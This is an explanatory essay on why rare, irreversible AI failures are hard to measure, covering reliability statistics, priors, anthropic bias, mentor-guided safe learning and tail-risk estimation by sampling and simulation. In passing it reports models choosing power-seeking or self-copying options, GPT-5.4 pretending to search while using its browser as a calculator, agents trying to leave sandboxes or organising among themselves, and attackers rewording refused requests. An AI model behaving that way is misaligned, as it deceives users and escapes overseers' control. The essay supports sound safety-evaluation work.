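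It is hard to show that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers would probably conclude that the versions were independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicted. They could see this only because the versions were fairly unreliable, failing on average on seven inputs in 10,000. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can never confirm independence at the failure rates that matter, although they can refute it. A developer who puts several AI safeguards in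 a row has the same problem.

These results concern what anyone can prove, and a system may be much safer than its owners can show. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s his colleague Bev Littlewood asked how Airbus had turned a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights into a claimed fact. Yet Strigini also lists scheduled air travel among the areas that operate remarkably safely. He advises writing out the probabilistic argument formally, which usually makes the claim more modest and shows what evidence it still needs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

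The safety of air travel is only partly reassuring, because aircraft designers could learn from accidents. Rasmussen placed aircraft accidents among those that lead to improvements one disaster at a time. A technology whose first disaster is unacceptable would have to be as safe as air travel is now from the start, and by Butler and Finelli's figures, testing alone could not show whether it was.

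### What the analyst believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that if a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half.

Suppose that before the first run every failure probability between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After *n* clean runs, Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next run is clean. If it is, the chance for the one after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. The chance that the next *n* runs are all clean is the product of these fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), close to one half when *n* is large.

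After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A user who wants to be 99% sure of a year without failure would therefore need to have already seen 99 years without one.

The result depends on a prior, the probabilities that an analyst gives to the possible failure rates before seeing any data, and more than one prior can express the assumption that nothing else is known. Another standard prior, from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance from 50% to 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out such conflicts and recommends a prior that includes what the analyst knows.

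A prior built on knowledge may affect the conclusion more than the failure-free record does. Suppose two analysts consider three possible failure rates for an AI model: one in 10,000 runs, one in a million, and one in 100 million. They agree that the worst rate has a 10% chance of being true but disagree about the other two. The model then completes a million runs without failing. This would be practically impossible at the worst rate, but would have a 37% chance of happening at one in a million and a 99% chance at one in 100 million. Each analyst's new beliefs are found by multiplying the prior probability of each rate by the chance of a failure-free record at that rate, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

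| Failure rate | First analyst, before | First analyst, after | Second analyst, before | Second analyst, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 4% | 80% | 75% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80% | 96% | 10% | 25% |
| Expected failures per billion runs | 10,108 | 54 | 10,801 | 751 |

The test was useful because it convinced both analysts that the worst failure rate was wrong. Before the test, that rate accounted for nearly all the failures they expected, so their forecasts were almost the same. Afterwards, their forecasts differed by a factor of 14, entirely because of their different prior beliefs. A million runs can barely distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in 100 million. The rarer the failure, the more the forecast depends on the analyst's priors, and for an irreversible failure it depends on them almost entirely.

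The same difficulty applies to a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running another million hours without failure, an analyst using the formula above would have to start with a belief equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, because the test supplies only 1,000 of the million hours needed.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that always using the pessimistic bound of 3/*n* can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old filter for dangerous requests has missed one in 1,000 tests and a new one has missed none in 100. Their upper bounds are about 0.5% and 3%, so a cautious developer keeps the old filter. The new one may be far better, but its bound is higher because it has been tested less. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds,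 because the components are unlikely to all be as bad as their bounds at once. These objections apply to the bound as an estimate of risk, and a developer can still use it to work out which failure rates the tests have ruled out.

### Disasters that leave no observers

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst would see any failure that happened. But some disasters would kill everyone who might have recorded them, or prevent those people from ever being born. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who look back at their own history will therefore underestimate how likely such disasters are.

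Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening on each of 100 planets in some period, and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it. On average, it happens on 50 planets, and observers survive on five of them. Observers are also alive on the 50 planets where it didn't happen, so only five of the 55 planets with observers have a record of the catastrophe. That is a recorded frequency of 9%, when the true risk is 50%. In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the recorded frequency is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). As *Q* approaches zero, so does the recorded frequency, for any *P* below 1.

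People agree on that arithmetic but disagree about what a survivor should infer from a clean record. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) rejects the claim that estimates drawn from the historical record are biased because past observers could not have seen such disasters. A planet that has gone through ten periods with nothing on record could be one of the dangerous planets or a safe one, where the risk is 1% per period.

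If the inhabitants of a planet with a clean record take their own existence for granted, they consider only planets that still have observers. Among these, about 99% of safe planets and about 39% of dangerous ones would have clean records, so their record favours the safe kind by a factor of only about 2.6. If they also count their existence as evidence, they compare the probabilities of escaping ten times in a row, which are about 90% for a safe planet and about one in 1,000 for a dangerous one. Their record then favours the safe kind by a factor of more than 900, whatever the value of *Q*.

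A well-known story by the philosopher John Leslie supports the second answer. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and all of them miss. He could only have observed a miss, because a hit would have killed him, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. One possible reply is that the prisoner was alive before the shots and knew he was likely to die, whereas people on a lucky planet never waited to find out whether they would exist. Philosophers have not settled whether that difference matters.

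Another objection is that survivorship bias may have only a small effect. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall conclude from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They find that survivorship bias is unlikely to change this bound much. The bound applies to asteroids and volcanoes, which threatened people throughout that time, but not to a hazard that people have only just created.

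For most AI failures the problem does not arise, because people outside the system would survive to investigate. It could matter for a failure that killed everyone, but the record is too short to support much of an argument about such failures. By the rule of three, even ten years without a disaster would be consistent with a rate of up to about three per decade, whichever side is right about observer selection.

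### Learning when a mistake is permanent

The calculations above assume a fixed system. But if an AI agent learns while it works, it matters whether it can find out which actions are dangerous without taking them.

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. For example, a program choosing between two advertisements must show both to learn which one people click on, and its regret grows each time it shows the worse one. With a typical algorithm, total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of decisions. After a million decisions, the program has lost about as much reward as it would by making 1,000 bad choices. That averages one bad choice per 1,000 decisions, and the average keeps falling. Theorists call this "no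 regret". It is a very good result for advertising, but it does not guarantee safety if any one of those 1,000 choices could be fatal.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one that gives a high reward forever and one that gives a low reward forever, with no way of knowing which is which. It may miss the high reward if it never tries an action, but it can't undo the choice if it tries the wrong one. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here.

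Standard theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error. Some theorists reset the agent at intervals, as when a game starts again. Others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. Less obviously, some judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a bad state it cannot leave then has no further regret, because no action available there would be any better. Plaut and colleagues object that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

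In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter study agents guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because an action it has neglected might turn out to be the best one. If some actions are traps, it will eventually try those too. They prove that the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They assume, roughly, that life in the true environment never becomes so good that the agent has nothing better left to look for.

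The theorem applies only to agents with that strong guarantee, so an agent with a more modest aim may not be subject to it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose one, called Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring and tries only to approach the mentor's performance.

### How often an agent must ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what a mentor would do. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never finds out how likely any action is to avoid catastrophe.

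The agent's overall chance of safety is the product of its chances of safety at each step, which makes the goal much stricter than usual. An agent that is 99.999% safe at each of a million steps has only about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. This total regret, not just the average per step, has to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, asking the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions.

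They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

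With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent can learn the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Under the risks assumed in this construction, a wrong action leads to catastrophe about once in 40,000 on average. The agent guesses wrong about half the time, so over 900,000 uninformed steps it can expect about 11 events that would each be fatal. Although a policy with no risk exists, the agent's chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

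The positive result covers cases where the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, and whenever it asks the mentor a question, it gives less weight to the policies that predicted the wrong answer. At each step it uses these weights to pick an action, then looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

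The weights keep the number of mistakes down, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. For a longer task, the agent sets a stricter similarity standard, and the theorists show that the total risk from its mistakes then shrinks towards zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks also shrinks, though more slowly.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn a reward, in an environment without resets where actions can have permanent effects. It compares the agent's whole history with the history the mentor would have had from the same start, so an agent that got permanently stuck with low rewards while its mentor secured high ones would score very badly. The agent still does nearly as well as the mentor, with the average difference per step going to zero. Similar earlier guarantees by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy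 assumed a limited number of possible states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. The new proof allows infinitely many, which is more realistic because an agent in the world rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

### What the guarantee would require in practice

The most demanding assumption is that a suitable mentor exists. The agent is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as its mentor, so if the mentor overlooks a hazard, the agent will too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. A surgeon supervising a surgical robot may come close to that standard. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an unauthorised message board and let the run continue, and an agent that copied their judgement would have learned that such boards were acceptable. It is not clear who could serve as the mentor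 for a hazard without precedent.

He must also answer before the agent acts, and he must do so very often. The bound on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*m* + 1)/(2*m* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *m* is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, an agent taking a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions with one feature, 100,000 with two and 530,000 with ten. With 100 features, it would ask at 93% of its steps. With ten features, the share of steps at which it asks would not fall to 1% until *T* reached 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. However, their agent starts with no knowledge, and they expect that examples collected in advance could reduce the number of questions considerably. Frontier models already have some knowledge from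 training, but nobody has proved a bound for that case.

Another assumption is local generalisation. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, copying it in a similar one must be almost as safe, with the added risk at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually mean about the same risk of cancer. Computer commands seem less likely to meet this assumption, because one wrong character in a folder name can turn a routine deletion into the loss of a whole archive.

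The theorists answer that the two commands are not really similar, and that a good distance measure would put them far apart. The agent does not need to know the formula, but it needs a detector that measures how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. The assumption therefore moves the difficulty into the detector, which in the proof never makes a mistake. Plaut and colleagues call building a perfect detector a major open problem. An error in the detector would be dangerous because the agent would be confident in exactly the situations where it should have asked.

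The mentor's policy must also belong to a class that the agent knows beforehand and can learn from a limited number of examples. This excludes the case in the negative result, where every section had its own unrelated answer. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. In addition, either the situations must not concentrate too heavily on a few hard cases or the class must meet a stricter condition. An opponent who keeps sending an agent the same kind of trap could violate the condition on situations. The agent must also be able to observe the full state of its environment, which an agent working on the internet cannot do.

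None of these theorems describes how current frontier models work. The procedure in the proof forces the agent to ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Developers can train a language model to ask for permission, but they have to test whether it does so in the cases that matter, and the rule of three limits what those tests can show. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

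Plaut and colleagues' model also leaves out near misses, since the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. People often become careful after a bad experience that stopped short of disaster, and the paper gives the example of someone who takes more care with food after serious food poisoning. Plaut and colleagues suggest that such learning might let an agent be cautious where no mentor is available, but they have no theorem for it yet.

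## Estimating rare failures by sampling and extrapolation

The rule of three counts every clean run the same, whether the chance of a dangerous answer was negligible or high. Language models generate answers partly at random, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and then one dangerous answer. A tester who can measure that one-in-10,000 chance learns something about the danger even from a query that has so far produced only refusals.

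The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate it by asking the same query many times. If the behaviour is giving one particular answer, they can also calculate the probability without sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next, so testers can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the model will give it about once in a million attempts.

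Most of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous queries. The tail quantile, *Q*(*n*), is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. *Q*(100) marks the top 1% of queries and *Q*(100,000) the top 0.001%. If customers send 100,000 queries, the worst of them will have an elicitation probability of roughly *Q*(100,000), which a test of 1,000 queries is too small to show.

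A dangerous answer can also become likely over many queries, even if no single query is likely to produce one. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), where *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the elicitation probabilities of the *n* queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

### Extending the line

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates *Q*(*n*) for a large number of queries from a much smaller test. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as *p* goes from 0 to 1. A line drawn through the scores therefore never gives a probability above 1.

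Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the score that one query in *n* reaches rises linearly with the logarithm of *n*. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern for elicitation probabilities. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

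On such a line, each tenfold increase in *n* adds the same amount to the score and so multiplies −ln *p* by the same fraction. Suppose that the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, −ln *p* shrinks by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase in *n* will also shrink it by a third.

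| Share of queries | −ln *p* | Score | Elicitation probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of score. In the measured part of the table, *p* itself grew a hundredfold. If an analyst assumed it would keep growing a hundredfold, the forecasts would be 1% and 100%, and the next would be 10,000%, which is impossible.

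The forecast is also sensitive to errors in the few scores that determine the line. If the second measured probability were about one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the last forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. So a threefold error in the measurement becomes a nearly sixfold error in the forecast, and the error would be larger for forecasts further along the line. With only ten points to fit, chance in which queries are sampled can easily cause an error of that size.

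### How good the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries about each one. In most of the experiments, they studied one particular harmful answer because they could calculate its probability directly. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecast against the calculated value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024.

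The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, and underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln *p* has a log-normal distribution. The baseline was too low in 72% of cases. The shape of such a curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

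The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer couldn't tell whether a given forecast was close or far off, because the method doesn't yet give a margin of error.

Fixing one answer in advance also misses answers that say the same thing in different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole answers and checked each for a keyword that would make it useful to an attacker. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. That is encouraging, but the experiment could only detect queries that produced the keyword at least once in a few hundred answers, so it did not test the very small probabilities that had made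 the other forecasts difficult.

The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) for jobs such as sales or medical advice, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. Multiple-choice answers may also be poor evidence of what a model does when it has real tools.

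All of these forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A service that answers a billion queries a day would need a forecast covering a million times as many queries as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, and in the example above it would put the worst query in a billion at about 45%. But nobody has checked a line that far out, because that would mean calculating the answer for a billion queries.

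The line could also stop holding beyond the test data. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model misbehave every time. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and its ten highest scores might still form a perfectly straight line. The next 90,000 queries would have an 83% chance of including the phrase at least once. Extrapolation works when the worst failures are more extreme versions of what the test measured, but it can't predict failures that have a separate cause, as irreversible failures may well have.

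A developer can reduce this problem by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. Rasmussen wanted the same kind of monitoring for a plant's assumptions. If the scores start to rise above the line, the developer can act before the model gives a dangerous answer.

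### Making a rare answer common

Sampling whole answers captures dangerous answers however they are worded, but it requires many samples when such answers are rare. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a dangerous answer, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none.

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by sampling from a distribution that makes it common and reweighting the results. Here the second distribution comes from an altered copy of the model that gives the dangerous answer more often. Suppose *f*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the probability that the altered copy does. The tester draws *k* answers from the copy, and a judge (usually another model) sets *h*(*x*) to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The estimate for the original model is

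(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*xᵢ*) × *f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*) over the *k* answers.

Each answer's weight is the ratio *f*/*g*. If the copy makes every harmful answer 2,000 times more likely, a query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 produces a harmful answer from the copy 20% of the time. About 100 of 500 samples are harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would take 1.25 million answers to reach the same standard error.

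That is the ideal case, because every harmful answer became more likely by the same factor. Suppose the model can produce the harmful answer in two ways. The first accounts for a tenth of the risk, and the copy uses it in 20% of samples. The second accounts for the other nine tenths, and the copy uses it in only one sample in 100,000. In 500 samples the second way almost never appears, so the estimate is nearly always about one in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In about one test in 200 it appears, with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to about 180 times the true value. The average over many tests is right, but a tester who runs only one will probably get an estimate that looks stable but is ten times too low.

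Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton applied importance sampling to this problem in 2024, estimating how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely next token. They searched for unusual inputs, while later work has mostly kept the query fixed and looked for unusual answers.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring the problem with ordinary sampling. They gave 313 harmful requests from a standard test set to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. They compared each model's most likely answer to a request with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

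| Model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with a harmful answer within 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B would appear almost perfectly safe in a test with one answer per request. Testing with too few samples can also rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples per request, but to more requests when there were over 1,000.

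The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The large differences between models under the same judge suggest that most of the figure for Llama is real, but this test may need a more accurate judge than an ordinary test does.

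Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling with altered copies of the same models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The reduction was far smaller than the 2,500-fold reduction in the ideal example, because real copies make some harmful answers much more common than others. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and the reduction was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

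The estimates could be checked only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. If one of those samples is harmful, the true probability could be anywhere from about 3 to 600 in a million. Requests with no harmful samples had to be left out of the comparison because there was nothing to check the estimate against. The estimates of the lowest probabilities, which would be the most useful for an irreversible failure, are therefore the least tested.

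Small changes in wording had a large effect on the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. When Phi-4 was asked a question about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A developer who had measured only the original would have underestimated the higher risk by a factor of about 200,000. The estimate for a single query is nearly useless as a measure of the risk from a topic.

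Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%, and the forecast was close. This test was easier than real use, since a random split would put rewordings of almost every question in both groups. Even so, it shows how the two methods can be combined. Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probabilities of whole answers, which Jones and colleagues mostly had to replace with the probability of one fixed answer. Extreme value theory can then extend these estimates to new queries.

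### Events as rare as one in a billion

Checking an estimate of one in a billion to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing events whose probabilities they could find another way. In most cases, the event was that a particular token appears in the next 10 to 50. At every step the model computes a probability for that token, even if it then picks a different one. Adding up these probabilities along ordinary runs, for as long as the token hasn't appeared, gives an accurate reference value.

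They train the altered copy in small steps that make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Across more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, they compared how much work importance sampling and ordinary sampling needed. For GPT-2 Small writing 50 tokens, and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy takes a lot of computing time, and including it reduced the advantage from about 84,000-fold to about 950-fold. For GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in ten million, the average reduction in work was more than 800-fold with training included.

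These numbers come from much easier conditions than a safety test. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters and is years out of date. The only other model, Gemma-2, has 2.6 billion, and the compute savings on it were generally smaller. They shrank much further when the event required three different words in any order. With training included, the best saving was 11-fold, and for the most common of these events, ordinary sampling used less than a hundredth as much compute. Whether a model helps with a weapon depends on the meaning of a whole answer, which is probably harder to handle than three words.

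The 800-fold saving also isn't evidence that this method is 40 times better than Angell and colleagues' method, because the advantage over ordinary sampling grows as events become rarer, and the two groups studied different events on different models.

A copy that makes a failure common is easier to build from examples of the failure, but a tester has no examples of a failure that has never happened. Yang and colleagues get around this by steering the search toward a condition that the failure requires. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, the condition might be issuing the delete command. The search will turn up many harmless deletions, which the judge can discard. If the search misses some route to the failure, however, the estimate will be too low, and Yang and colleagues warn that a tester can't confirm from the observed weights that the search has covered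 every route.

Importance sampling is harder on long tasks because the weight of a whole answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. Suppose the copy's probability for each token is randomly 5% higher or lower than the original's. Over 50 tokens, the total weight typically varies by a factor of about 1.4. Over the 100,000 tokens an agent might write during a long task, it varies by a factor of several million, so a handful of samples with very large weights determine the estimate. No one has shown that importance sampling works at that length.

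### Models that testers can only query

Importance sampling needs the exact probability that the original model assigns to each answer, and building the altered copy usually requires access to the model's parameters. An outside tester of a commercial model often has neither. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers.

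One method estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. One experiment used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt, which wastes computing power. The tester ran 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. The tester then made small changes to those prompts, keeping only the changes whose replies were also at least that long, until there were 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of these replies had at least 1,719 tokens. In the next round, the longest tenth had at least 8,118, and in the last round 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

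The whole procedure used 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one reply of that length, too few to estimate the rate reliably. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models, and their results agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases they compared. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

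The method needs a scale that measures how close a reply is to the failure, so that each round can get closer. Length is a natural scale, because a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800 is. It's much less clear what counts as halfway to helping with a biological weapon. A judge could grade how useful each answer is, but if the dangerous answers don't resemble the moderately useful ones, the rounds will move towards the wrong kind of answer.

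The prompts were also unlike anything a customer would type. Each was a string of 40 tokens that a formula picked from a small model's vocabulary, and the filter protecting Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of them. When Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts with a different small model, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They describe their figures as controlled comparisons, which don't estimate how often something will happen in real use.

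### Matching the test to real use

All of these methods, like the rule of three, assume that test conditions match real use. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, is a source of error separate from rarity. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this error can be for real products in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, OpenAI counted them the same way in real conversations. For GPT-5.4, it fixed the predictions used in the main analysis before looking at the results.

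Most of the simulation's predictions for three releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But its predictions of the rates themselves were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption mainly when the rate had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

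The largest error involved GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and much less to changes in what users asked. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected cause, so later predictions may be more accurate.

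These failures were fairly common by the standards of irreversible harm. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance, which is importance sampling applied to the queries. They point out that even this would fail if a new model could do something that the old conversations would not elicit.

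Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and services that change while they work. Testers can't give an unreleased model access to the real ones, since it might cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using past records and a copy of the code the agent was working on. When GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated runs, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. That is a good result for simulating one agent's next steps, but simulating runs separately would probably not have predicted the July attack, in which the agents influenced one another.

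An outside auditor could also get useful estimates of ordinary misbehaviour from public data, without access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

Attackers are a more serious problem than changing customers. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers draw their queries from a fixed pool and don't learn from the model's answers. A real attacker can reword a refused request 25 times and keep the version that comes closest to working. He can also repeat a query, and if its elicitation probability is one in 1,000, he has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. A developer can account for repetition by including the number of attempts in the estimate, but accounting for new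 jailbreaks is much harder because they may work in ways that no test query did.

### What the judge has to recognise

Testers must define a behaviour before they can estimate its probability. In May 2026 a tester at OpenAI could have estimated how often an agent would try to leave its sandbox, but probably would not have thought to estimate how often 1,200 agents would organise themselves on a shared software service. Williams and colleagues do search their simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and in a retrospective test the search found the calculator trick. But that trick was fairly common, and it is their only example.

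The judge must also wrongly flag harmless answers less often than the model gives harmful ones. If a model gives one harmful answer in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, a million answers will produce about 11 flags, of which ten are false. People can check 11 answers by hand, but at a billion answers a day they would have 11,000 to check.

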